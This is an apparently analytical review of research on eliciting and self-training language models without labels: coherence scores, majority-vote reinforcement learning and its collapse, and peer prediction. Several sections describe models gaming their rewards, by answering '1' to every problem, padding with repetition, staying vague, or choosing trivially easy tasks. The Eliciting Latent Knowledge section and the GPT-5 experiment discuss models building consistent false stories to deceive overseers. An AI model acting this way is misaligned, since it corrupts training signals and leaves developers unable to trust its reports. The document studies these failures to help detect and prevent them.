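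In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods under such conditions. In place of ICM, they used a simpler relative that they call bootstrapped few-shot prompting. The model labels the inputs, then repeatedly relabels them, using its previous labels as examples in the prompt. Several of the same researchers had earlier found that this produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute, so ICM's elaborate search may not be necessary.

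They gave a model one right and one wrong solution to each mathematics problem and added a distraction to one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the distraction was a statement that a character agreed with the solution, less than 5 when it was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of grammatical tense. In another test, they asked whether political claims from a fact-checking site were correct, and almost every method produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. This is worrying for the proposed loop because politics is one of the areas where people most want a check that does not depend on human raters.

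Canavan and colleagues also varied the mix of training examples. These methods could naturally be used to detect malicious code, but nearly all real code is harmless. When at least 99 per cent of the examples were safe, every method that learned from them ranked safe commands above malicious ones at most 75 per cent of the time. A probe trained instead on simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 87 per cent with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but 67 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter version. So, at least for a large model, a few easy questions with known answers can be more useful than many relevant questions without them.

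Finally, they mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and scores near the middle to the politics. They measured how much of the spread in the scores came from the mathematics. A result of 50 per cent would mean both kinds received equally confident scores. No method without labels for the task itself reached 60 per cent, although some distinguished right from wrong solutions well. The researchers admit that the mixture is artificial. But a developer who applied such a method to moral philosophy could get confident labels without learning whether the questions had answers.

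They tried to fix this by combining many probes, and separately by training a probe on both easy labelled statements and hard unlabelled ones. Each method helped in some cases, but neither worked reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because developers would use these methods where they have no correct answers to compare with.

### A definition of coherence

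ICM's score works in many experiments, but that alone doesn't explain why fitting answers together should make them more accurate. Qiu and colleagues offer a theory. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁ to aₙ as the logarithm of their joint probability, which a model can compute by predicting each answer from the ones before it:

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

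If the probabilities follow the rules of probability theory, the order of the questions makes no difference. A language model's probabilities follow those rules only roughly, since rearranging the examples in a prompt can change its predictions.

Their example is about sauces, and the table gives the probability of each combination of answers to two questions, one about burgers and one about French fries.

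| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Another sauce on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on fries | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Another sauce on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

For burgers alone, mustard has a probability of 0.35 and mayonnaise 0.3. For fries alone, ketchup has a probability of 0.35 and mayonnaise 0.3. A program that chose the most probable answer to each question separately would never choose mayonnaise. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3, or −1.74. Mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has a coherence of log₂ 0.175, or −2.51.

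Mutual predictability differs slightly from coherence because it predicts each answer from all the others, not only the earlier ones. In this example the two measures agree. Knowing that someone puts mayonnaise on fries makes mayonnaise on burgers certain, and vice versa, so the mutual predictability of that pair is log₂ 1 + log₂ 1 = 0, the highest possible. For mustard and ketchup it is log₂ 0.5 + log₂ 0.5 = −2.

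Suppose only 1 per cent of people put mayonnaise on both, and the other four combinations are equally common. The mutual predictability of the two pairs does not change, so mayonnaise on both still scores higher on that measure. But its coherence drops to −6.64, while that of mustard with ketchup rises to −2.01. Mutual predictability can therefore favour a set of answers that support one another closely but were very improbable to begin with, as the parts of a conspiracy theory might be. Philosophers object to reflective equilibrium for the same reason, saying that beliefs which only support one another are circular. Coherence is less vulnerable to this problem because it includes the probability of the first answer on its own, without support from the rest of the set.

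### Finding a coherent set

Qiu and colleagues search for coherent sets with Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. The program starts with some answer to every question. It picks a question at random, hides its answer, and has the model write a new one given all the other questions and answers. After many repetitions, each set of answers appears with a frequency proportional to 2^(βχ), where a larger β favours coherent sets more strongly. Mayonnaise on both would appear 30 per cent of the time with β = 1 and about 68 per cent of the time with β = 4.

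This guarantee holds only if the program can get from any set of answers to any other by changing one answer at a time, which it can't do in the table. Starting from mustard and ketchup, it would have to pass through a combination such as mayonnaise and ketchup, which has a probability of zero. If those probabilities were tiny but not zero, the program would eventually make the change, though it might take a very long time. A model whose false beliefs fit together could get stuck in the same way, because correcting any one of them would make it clash with the rest. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the search can be slow, especially when β is large.

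They use this framework to connect several existing methods. In debate, two copies of a model argue for and against a claim, and each rewrites its argument after reading the other's. This is exactly equivalent to Gibbs sampling with only two questions, "What is the case for?" and "What is the case against?", in which both answers change at once. The equivalence implies that the two arguments will come to fit each other as parts of one exchange, but not that the side with the better argument is right or that a judge will recognise the better argument.

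In the simplest form of bootstrapping, the model answers questions in order, with all its earlier answers in the prompt, and never revises them. This approximates Gibbs sampling when β is close to 1. ICM is closely related but not a special case, because it maximises mutual predictability instead of coherence. It is practical only when each question has few possible answers, whereas Gibbs sampling can handle free text.

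### What the theory proves

Suppose that N of the questions, chosen at random, have known answers. Let α be the accuracy of a set of answers on all the questions and α_N its accuracy on those N. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, every possible set satisfies

|α − α_N| ≤ √[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ 2N].

The more coherent a set of answers is, the closer its accuracy on all the questions must be to its accuracy on the known ones. This is because few sets can have a high probability, so one of them is unlikely to match the known answers by luck and fail elsewhere.

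The guarantee can be very weak. If each of 10,000 answers has a probability of about 99.3 per cent given the earlier ones, their coherence is about −100. With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, the accuracy on all the questions could then be 32 percentage points lower than on the known ones. If the probabilities were about 93 per cent, coherence would be about −1,000 and the bound would allow a difference of 100 points, so it would not rule out any level of accuracy.

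The main theorem is about which model should supply the probabilities. This model is called the prior. Suppose a developer picks the set of answers that does best on the known questions after subtracting a penalty for low coherence. The theorem gives a lower bound on the accuracy of that set in very unlucky cases, where δ is extremely small. The bound is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues infer that a pretrained language model is the natural choice, because it is the closest prior available to developers.

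They caution that the method with the best lower bound may not be the best method, because the bound may be far below what methods achieve, and typical cases are not worst cases. They have not compared coherence with other penalties in experiments. The theorem also may not apply to the pretrained model, which approximates the process that generated its training text. Where most writers repeat a myth, that process differs from the one that generates correct answers.

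The theorem also relies on some known answers, while the methods it is supposed to explain use none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the text a model has already learned from can serve as the known answers. Maximising coherence alone would then give the same result as balancing it against accuracy on known questions, provided there are about as many unlabelled questions as relevant examples in the training text. Their argument uses approximations that they have not proved, and they call it heuristic.

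They respond to the objection that a coherent set can be false by arguing that most false systems of belief conflict with the training text, which makes those systems less coherent. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the right set. The reply is reasonable for an eccentric theory that few people have written about, but it does not help with an error that runs through the training text, because the correct answers would then conflict with that text.

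### Testing the theory

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 solve groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics. In some cases it solved them honestly, and in others they told it to write solutions that were incorrect but convincing. Qwen3-0.6B, a model far too small to follow the mathematics, then scored the solutions. When the score was simply the probability of each solution's text, the deceptive solutions scored higher. They next computed how much more probable the solutions were together than separately:

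log₂ P(s₁, …, s₅) − [log₂ P(s₁) + … + log₂ P(s₅)].

The honest solutions scored higher on this measure, which is the logarithm of Shogenji's measure of coherence, extended to five items. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a deceptive solution fits badly with solutions to related problems because it has to leave out true statements that would expose it.

It is intriguing that a weak model exposed deception by a much stronger one, but the comparison was not very demanding. The small model never had to label solutions as correct or incorrect, and the probability of a text mostly reflects how predictable its wording is. The stronger model was also instructed to deceive, and Qiu and colleagues say that natural or trained deception might look different. Their claim that being plausible across many related questions is equivalent to being truthful goes too far, because a deceiver who used the same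 false formula in all five solutions might well have made them fit together.

A second experiment tested whether coherence improves answers. It used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a billion-parameter model, and 100 problems at a time from GSM8K. In each of 40 rounds, the program kept some answers as examples and had the model rewrite the others. The table shows average accuracy over 100 runs.

| Share of answers kept as examples | At the start | Best round of each run | After 40 rounds |
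|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 24.9 | 45.9 | 35.6 |
| 45 per cent | 24.9 | 41.6 | 33.6 |
| 65 per cent | 24.9 | 38.4 | 31.9 |
| 85 per cent | 24.9 | 34.6 | 27.7 |

The improvement from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent is real and required no labels. The peak of 45.9 per cent is harder to interpret because it averages the best of 40 rounds in each run, and a developer without an answer key could not have known which round was best. Picking the highest of many noisy results also overstates what the method achieves. The best round came halfway through on average, so continuing to increase coherence eventually made the answers worse. Some early runs collapsed, and the researchers then prevented this by drawing each new answer from the model's original distribution half the time.

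On 200 problems not used in the search, accuracy rose from about 30 to 40 per cent. Meta reports 44.4 per cent for the same model with a different prompt. Coherence therefore seems to have elicited an ability the model already had, which a good prompt would also have brought out, rather than adding a new skill.

### Which model should judge

If the theory is right, it should matter whether the model used to measure coherence has learned mainly from text or from human preferences. Qiu and colleagues compared base models, chat models trained on human feedback, and reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers, all from the Qwen3 family. They used each one to measure the coherence of eight other models' answers to open research questions. They then checked whether models with more coherent answers also ranked higher on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two answers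 they prefer.

Small base, chat and reasoning models did about equally well as judges. As the judges grew, base models improved the most, chat models did worst, and reasoning models came in between. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, an earlier and less formal account of this work, adds that larger chat and reasoning models agreed less with the LMArena ranking than smaller ones did. The suggested explanation is that base models use their extra capacity to represent the world more accurately, while chat models use some of it to represent the style that people like. A developer who wants to measure coherence should therefore probably use a base model, even if a chat model wrote the answers.

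This evidence comes from eight models, and it is indirect because LMArena records which answers people prefer, not which are true. Chat models did not predict those votes best, which is surprising if chat training fills a model with human preferences. According to the earlier account, the length and style of the answers do not explain the correlation, but a more capable model could still give more popular and more consistent answers without being right more often on any particular question.

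The same project tested whether training a model for one quality improves another. Training models on known outcomes to forecast more accurately also made their answers more consistent. The researchers also tried training for consistency and other qualities, but none of this training made the forecasts more accurate.

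## What training on consistency does to the signal

A consistency score that tracks truth can stop doing so once a developer trains a model to raise it. There is a hint of this in Qiu and colleagues' results, where a small Llama model's accuracy peaked about halfway through the search for coherent answers and then declined. Reinforcement learning optimizes the score much more strongly, because each round changes the model that produces the next round's votes.

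Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 problems 32 times and earns a reward of 1 for every answer that matches the most common one for that problem. If the most common answer gets 60 per cent of the votes on average, the average reward is 0.6. This rises to 1 if the model learns to solve all the problems, but also if it always gives the answer it already favoured, right or wrong, or if it answers "1" to every problem. The reward is the same in all three cases, so training tends towards whichever is easiest to reach from where the model starts.

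### One answer to every problem

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among its own answers. At each step the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. With 12,000 problems from MATH, or 919 from past AIME competitions, its accuracy on separate competition tests rose about as much as when it was trained with an answer key. With DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy quickly rose to roughly twice its starting level and peaked after 400 to 600 steps. It then collapsed, while a model trained on the answer key kept improving.

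After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a few unrelated words or symbols and the number 1. When asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then 1, though the correct answer is eight. The reward had jumped just as accuracy fell, so the training algorithm had increased the reward as it was designed to. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO, and the first model collapsed on MATH after more than two passes through the problems.

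It is less obvious why the model starts to favour "1", which is rarely the right answer. This plausibly starts with problems the model can't solve. Its 32 answers to such a problem might include three 1s and 29 different wrong numbers, so "1" wins with three votes. The algorithm that Shafayat and colleagues used compares each reward with the average of the other 31, so each of the three winners gets a push of 1 − 2 ÷ 31, or +0.94, and each of the rest gets −0.10. Wilson and colleagues found that a single wrong vote does little harm when errors on different problems push the model in different directions. But votes for "1" on a hundred hard problems all push it towards "1", which then becomes more common and wins more votes.

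This account is a conjecture, but Wilson and colleagues found that errors accumulate slightly over time. They compared the directions of the errors that voting introduced at nine successive training steps, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Errors from different steps scored 0.03 on average, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the updates from an answer key. This overlap hardly matters over nine steps, but it might over several hundred. By step 20, the voting reward exceeded the model's true accuracy by 15 percentage points, up from 9 at the start. In a parallel run with an answer key, the gap stayed at 9 or 10.

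### How a favourite answer takes over

A model can also become confidently wrong one question at a time, without ever giving the same answer to everything. He and colleagues calculated how this happens. Let p be the probability that the model gives its favourite answer to a question, and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If the model trained on one vote until it could gain no more, the new probability would be

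p′ = p e^(1/β) ÷ (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, the probability of an answer that starts at 40 per cent rises to 64, 83 and 93 per cent in three rounds. A real training step moves the probability in the same direction, but by less. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result, that training on votes drives the probability of the most probable answer towards certainty, so if that answer is wrong, the error becomes fixed.

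He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. On the other three, training changed whether the answer was correct.

Training on one problem can still help with another. After training on problems where its most confident answers were mostly wrong, the model began to solve two problems it had not trained on. But it had also learned to solve those two when it trained on them directly, so it was probably already close to solving them, which makes this weaker evidence of general improvement.

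### Pleasing the judge in other ways

Confidence rewards give a model further ways to raise its score without improving its answers. He et al. trained the same model with five different rewards and tuned the settings for each. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses shorter, because every extra token lowers that probability.

Rewards that average over tokens had the opposite effect. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5. If the model adds 100 tokens of repetition, each almost certain and with an entropy of 0.02, the average falls to 0.26. The reward improves although the answer is the same. The model learned to repeat itself with both averaged rewards of this form that He and colleagues tested. Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly. Even with the most stable settings the team could find, training collapsed after about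 1,000 steps.

A judge that reads the response can also be biased towards certain kinds of response, which a model then learns to produce. Wilson and colleagues tested a reward model trained by others. It pushed in almost the right direction, at 0.982 on their scale, but its errors favoured the same kinds of response on many questions, so they do not cancel out as voting errors do. This may be why the self-judging models that Rentschler and Roberts trained did well after short training and collapsed after long training. A model can also pass a consistency check by being vague, as did the models that described their own principle as "be safe" and so never contradicted themselves.

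A model that chooses its own questions can also raise its consistency by choosing ones it will answer the same way each time. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) had a model propose tasks it could or could not do, then judge eight times whether each task was feasible. The reward was the share of judgements that agreed with the majority. In spot checks, they found that the model had begun to propose tasks that were far too simple or too complicated, and to use keywords that made agreement likely. For example, a text-only model will reliably judge that it can't generate an image. They filtered out such keywords, near-duplicates and garbled tasks.

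With the filters, a Llama model's score on a separate set of answerable and unanswerable questions rose from 56.1 to 63.1 per cent, and a Qwen model's rose from 62.2 to 68.3 per cent. Both scores levelled off after 25 to 30 rounds. The method improved the models only after people had noticed the exploits and blocked them by hand. Spot checks will not find every exploit, especially on questions where a reader can't easily recognise a bad task.

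Chen and colleagues had a model write its own problems, and considered having the proposer also supply a solution against which to mark the solver. They rejected this because both roles use the same pretrained model, so there is no reason to trust one over the other. They used a majority vote instead, which is open to much the same objection.

### Which models collapse, and on which questions

Results differ greatly between models. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained several Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems at a time. Majority voting produced lasting improvement only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which its developers had trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. It improved in both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as it converged on a single output.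 Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every case.

He and colleagues found a similar pattern. The base model Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a version fine-tuned on worked examples improved before it failed. Qwen2.5-1.5B had failed by step 200, but a related model trained on the reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 was still giving mostly correct rewards at the end of training. The simplest explanation is that a model whose preferred answers are more often correct has more to gain from reinforcing them and takes longer to exhaust those gains.

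Weak models can be prepared for this kind of training. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with written reasoning. After that, training on votes improved the model substantially. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not prepare it for training on votes, even after the extra mathematical text. They argue that a model must first learn to reach answers by reasoning that supports them, because otherwise it can raise its reward by memorising answers. But they had kept only reasoning that led to a correct answer, so their method still needs an answer key before training on votes begins.

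Surprisingly, training on more problems can also make the model less stable. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. The model remained stable with 128 or fewer problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Repetition can't be the cause, since the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the size of the training set matters because training on a problem stops by itself once all 32 answers to it agree. The answers then earn the same reward, so none does better than the average. A small set soon reaches this point. With a large set, the model keeps meeting new problems on which its answers disagree, and it can make them agree on every problem by adopting a rule such as "answer 1". This would also explain why Llama models did better when Zuo and colleagues trained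 them on the questions of a single test than when Rahman and colleagues trained them on a larger set.

Stopping early in this way protects a model from collapse, but the model can still learn wrong answers. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which most of the model's votes went to a wrong answer. Within 100 steps the model had settled on wrong answers to all of them, yet its accuracy on two competition tests improved. This training can't have taught it the right answers, so the gain probably came from eliciting abilities it already had. Anyone using the training to find answers to those 32 problems would have got a confident wrong answer to each.

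The difficulty of the training problems has a clearer effect. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, the model did not collapse in three passes through them, and it reached about the same accuracy as a model trained on the whole set with an answer key. Choosing the easy problems by how often the model's answers agreed worked as well as choosing them by how often the answers were right, so the method needs no labels. However, the model never trains on the problems it most needs to improve on, and the average reward was soon about 0.9, which left little to learn from.

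He et al. propose testing a model by how many training steps it takes to collapse. They trained seven models with aggressive settings, and the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key. The test used less than a fifth as much computation as the full training runs. They also claim that the test needs no ground truth, but this seems mistaken, because they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards match those from an answer key.

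### Stopping in time and holding the model back

The most direct remedy is to stop training before accuracy declines. Shafayat and colleagues set aside about 170 DAPO problems with known answers, 1 per cent of the total. The model's accuracy on these peaked at nearly the same step as its accuracy on the other tests, so stopping there preserved almost all the gains. A sample of 170 measures accuracy only to within several percentage points, but that is precise enough to detect a collapse.

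Grading a sample of questions with known answers works less well if those questions differ from the rest. A developer who grades arithmetic while training on moral philosophy could see steady progress in arithmetic and learn nothing about the model's moral philosophy. Without any known answers, a developer can still watch for sudden jumps in the reward and in the model's distance from its starting point, both of which accompanied the DAPO collapse. Counting how many different questions get the same answer would also help. None of these checks would detect a model that was gradually becoming more confident in different wrong answers to different questions.

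Another common remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from the starting model. The formula from He and colleagues measures the penalty from the latest model instead, so nothing stops the probability of the favourite answer from rising. Measuring it from the starting model limits the rise. With a penalty weight (β) of 1, an answer that starts at 40 per cent can't rise above about 64 per cent. But developers generally use far weaker penalties. Shafayat and colleagues set β to 0.001, which in this calculation lets training multiply the odds of an answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 435 digits.

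With a penalty of 0.1, training could multiply an answer's odds by up to about 22,000. An answer with a starting chance of one in a million could then reach only about 2 per cent, while a popular wrong answer at 40 per cent could still rise above 99.99. The penalty could therefore keep a model from adopting an absurd answer but still let it entrench a misconception. It would also hold back a right answer just as firmly if the model had hardly ever given it before. In experiments by He and colleagues, varying the penalty and other settings mostly changed when the collapse happened.

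### Freezing the labels or the judge

A developer can also take the votes once, before training, and use the winning answers as fixed labels. The model then gets no reward for answering "1" to everything, except where the label is 1. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels made training on DAPO much more stable and gave about the same accuracy as fresh votes did at their best. Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer, and Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of the labels corrupted. Fixed labels with many mistakes can therefore be safer than votes that change with the model.

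Wilson and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about labels stored from the frozen starting model. In their experiments, these labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but moved the model much less in the direction an answer key would have. The two findings are compatible. Stored labels can't improve, so they repeat the same errors on every pass and, as the model learns, begin to mark some of its new right answers as wrong. Fresh votes are probably better for a short run and stored labels for a long one.

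Freezing a judge gives less protection than freezing labels. A stored label is a fixed string that the model's output can't alter. A frozen judge still scores each new response, so training can push the model towards responses that the judge overrates. Rentschler and Roberts saw similar results whether the evaluator was frozen or trained along with the model, and one model trained by Gadetsky and colleagues learned to exploit a separate scorer. A developer could replace the judge from time to time, although new judges from the same family may well have the same weaknesses.

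### Asking more demanding questions

Comparing answers to different questions should make agreement harder to fake. *Co-rewarding* (2025) has a model vote on the original and a reworded version of each problem. In tests on three Qwen models trained on MATH, the accuracy of ordinary majority votes fell sharply during training, but with the rewordings it stayed stable and ended higher. Still, rewording doesn't rule out collapse in principle, because a model could answer "1" to both versions.

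A better check adds a related question whose answer differs from the original's. If the model must also give the solution plus 7, answering "1" to both questions fails. However, a model could still pass by answering 1 to the first and 8 to the second for every problem. To rule that out, the related question has to use the content of the original. For the equation 3x + 5 = 20, a developer can ask the model to multiply its proposed solution by 3 and add 5. A model that proposes 1 must then either answer 8, which doesn't match the 20 in the equation, or make a mistake in simple arithmetic.

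He and colleagues tested a check of this kind on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination is difficult, but checking one takes a single calculation. The model judged its own solutions, and its judgements served as the reward. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model found solutions that its own judge wrongly accepted. Reward accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles solved kept rising. A version of the model that could follow instructions improved from just over 60 per cent to over 80 per cent. The base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the request for a check.

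He and colleagues class this with external checks such as running a program, because the rules of arithmetic determine what is right. But here the model had to apply those rules itself, so the check was only as reliable as its arithmetic. In history or law, an answer can seldom be substituted back into the question so cleanly, and the check is another judgement, which training can also distort.

### A false story that stays consistent

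In all these failures the model gets worse at the task or stays wrong. It would be more troubling if a model represented the truth accurately but gave false answers that were consistent with one another. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by predicting what the cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with a camera so that it still shows one. The system could predict that image while also representing, somewhere in its internal activity, that the diamond is gone.

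The developers want to train a reporter, a component that reads this internal activity and answers questions about it. They can grade its answers only in situations they understand. In those situations, a reporter that describes what the system represents would score perfectly, but so would one that gives the answer a person looking at the screen would believe. The two reporters differ only when the screen misleads people, which is when the developers most need an honest answer.

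Consistency checks might favour the honest reporter. If the diamond has gone, its stand should be lighter, an alarm wire might be cut, and someone must have left with it. An honest reporter draws its answers about these from a single source, and they agree because the events really happened together. A reporter that imitates human beliefs may contradict itself, since people often do, and removing the contradictions takes further work. Asking each question separately makes this harder, because the reporter can't see its earlier answers and has to follow a rule that produces the same false story every time.

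Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that consistency checks may make dishonesty require more computation without ruling it out. A sufficiently capable reporter could construct a complete false world, such as one in which a theft never happened, and answer every question from it as consistently as an honest reporter would. Asking more questions would eventually stop adding much difficulty, because the same false world could supply all the answers. Honest reporting may also take a lot of computation, since a machine's internal concepts may be difficult to translate into ordinary language. If translating them takes more computation than inventing a false world, then selecting for consistent reporters that use little computation would favor the dishonest reporter.

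The deceptive solutions that Qiu and colleagues obtained from GPT-5 were less consistent with one another than the honest ones, which suggests that deception does make consistency harder to achieve. But nobody had trained GPT-5 to pass that check. Once consistency is rewarded, training will favour deceptions that pass the check over those that fail it, so the contradictions that would have exposed deception disappear first. A developer who suspects deception therefore has reason to keep some checks out of training and use them only for testing. Known answers offer limited help, because a model could answer truthfully where people can check its answers and deceive them elsewhere.

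### Paying for honest reports

Economists have studied a related problem in people, who may report carelessly or dishonestly when nobody can verify their reports. Paying two people whenever their reports match has the same defect as majority voting, because both earn the most by always saying the same thing. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed an alternative called peer prediction, which pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's. Its scoring rule makes honesty the best choice if the others are honest. But the scheme has other stable outcomes, including some in which the reports carry no information.

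Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, dealt with the simplest of these by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. In outline, the reward is

agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions.

Suppose half the correct answers are "yes", and two people are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently. They agree on the same question in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of cases. One person's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question in 0.5 of cases. The reward is the difference, 0.18. If both always say "yes", they agree every time on the same question and on different questions, so the reward is 0. A language model trained on this reward would likewise earn nothing by answering "1" to everything. The reward has the same form as the measure that detected GPT-5's deceptive solutions,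 which compared the solutions' joint probability with their separate probabilities.

The subtraction does not remove shared errors that vary from question to question. Two copies of a model could answer "yes" whenever a question has an even number of letters. They would always agree on the same question and agree half the time on different ones, so they would earn 0.5, much more than the honest pair. Two copies with the same misconceptions would also earn 0.5. The guarantee of honesty assumes that people's errors are independent given the truth, which is not the case for two samples from one model.

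*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to overrule a mistaken majority. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method selects the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose 60 per cent of a group believe that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey and expect 90 per cent to agree. The other 40 per cent know it is Ankara but, knowing the mistake is common, expect 70 per cent to say Istanbul. The average prediction for Istanbul is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82 per cent. Only 60 per cent choose it, so the method selects Ankara.

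A developer could similarly ask a model for its answer and for what most people would say, and compare the two. Training text often describes popular mistakes as mistakes, so the model may be able to predict them. But in a human crowd the informed minority and the mistaken majority are different people, while a model's samples all come from the same parameters. If the model has learned only the mistake, its prediction of what most people would say can't help correct it. If the developer uses the comparison as a training reward, the model can also raise its score by distorting that prediction.

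Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that low-effort shared signals are an unavoidable problem whenever reporters can coordinate on them. They compare peer prediction with a simpler scheme that checks a random sample of reports against a trusted evaluation and pays a fixed amount for the rest. For a large class of peer-prediction methods, the simpler scheme gives stronger incentives for honesty and needs less ground truth. Using it on a language model would require trusted answers to at least a few questions of each kind that matters, and the model must not be able to predict which questions will be checked.

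## Whether a model can improve past the human text it learned from

Even if a developer avoids the collapses and exploits that self-marking can cause, it is unclear how much a model could learn beyond what its training text taught it. People who say a model has gone beyond imitation may mean that it is more reliable than the average author, that it is better than any author, or that it knows something no text contained. Self-checking can make a model more reliable than the average author and may help it surpass every author on some questions, but it cannot supply a fact that the text does not settle.

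### Averaging out mistakes

The forum post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* argues that a model can write better text than it learned from, because training on many authors can average out their individual mistakes. It compares this to a contest at a fair, studied by the English scientist Francis Galton in 1906, in which people guessed the weight of an ox. High guesses cancelled low ones, and the median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds, close to the ox's actual weight of 1,198.

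Averaging does nothing about a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose each guess is the true weight plus a bias b common to all the guessers plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The average of N independent guesses then has an expected squared error of

b² + σ² ÷ N.

If σ is 75 pounds and there is no shared bias, the average of 787 guesses will typically miss by about 2.7 pounds. But if the animal's thick coat raises everyone's guess by 40 pounds, the average will miss by about 40, and another 10,000 guesses won't reduce that error. The post claims that the fair-goers had no bias, but the contest shows only that any shared bias was small for this ox. One commenter asked why bias couldn't account for most of the error elsewhere, which is a fair question about politics or popular science.

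Another commenter noted that if each person had been free of bias, Galton could have asked one person many times. Majority voting is roughly like asking one person many times, so it doesn't remove the model's consistent mistakes. Differences between authors can cancel out only because the model learned from many authors.

Even then, a base model doesn't give the average automatically. If it had learned the 787 guesses perfectly, its own guesses would be just as scattered. The developer would have to sample many guesses and take the median, or train the model to give the median directly. Either method can also discard an expert's unusual answer, which may be the right one.

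### Conclusions that nobody has drawn

A model could also be right about something that no author wrote down. Suppose one web page gives a bridge's weight limit as 12 tonnes and another gives a lorry's weight as 14 tonnes. It follows that the lorry should not cross, even if nobody has written that. A commenter on the post gave a better example from biology. Darwin saw an orchid with a particular shape, inferred that a moth with a long proboscis must exist, and turned out to be right. Similarly, a base model can outdo hired annotators at guessing an author's gender by using patterns of style that perhaps no single author described.

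Other new statements require only calculation. Two long numbers that nobody has multiplied still have a definite product, and a theorem follows from its axioms before anyone proves it. An extreme example from the discussion under the post is a web page that lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. The page's author only had to compute the hashes, but a program that predicted the texts perfectly would have to reverse them. Predicting human text perfectly can therefore take more ability than people have, though this doesn't show that training would ever produce that ability.

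Self-checking could help a model draw new conclusions, because different routes to a true conclusion should agree. Deductive Closure Training does this on a small scale by training a model on what its claims imply. Long arguments are riskier because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is right 95 per cent of the time, independently, the argument is right only about 60 per cent of the time, so the model has to catch most of its own errors.

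### Measurements that nobody recorded

Another commenter raised the case of a newly discovered species of bacterium, whose properties can't be worked out from earlier papers. Suppose it grows best at either 37 or 42 degrees, and nothing in the training text favours either. If a model slightly prefers 37, repeated voting over its own answers can make it answer 37 every time. It can also give answers about the organism's habitat and enzymes that are consistent with 37, but the chance that 37 is right is still 50 per cent.

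Information theory has a general result about this, the data-processing inequality. Let W be the unknown fact, D the training text, M the trained model and A an answer that M gives after any amount of self-training. If nothing else connects A with W, then

I(W; A) ≤ I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D),

where I(X; Y) is the amount of information that Y carries about X. If the text carries no information about the temperature, neither does the answer.

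Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask why self-training should ever help, given this inequality. They answer that a model may contain knowledge that is hard to extract, so the obstacle is computation rather than missing information. The inequality doesn't account for how much computation is needed to derive something, so anyone who has the axioms counts as already having all the theorems. A model can therefore prove something new without violating the inequality, but it can't discover the temperature by checking its own answers.

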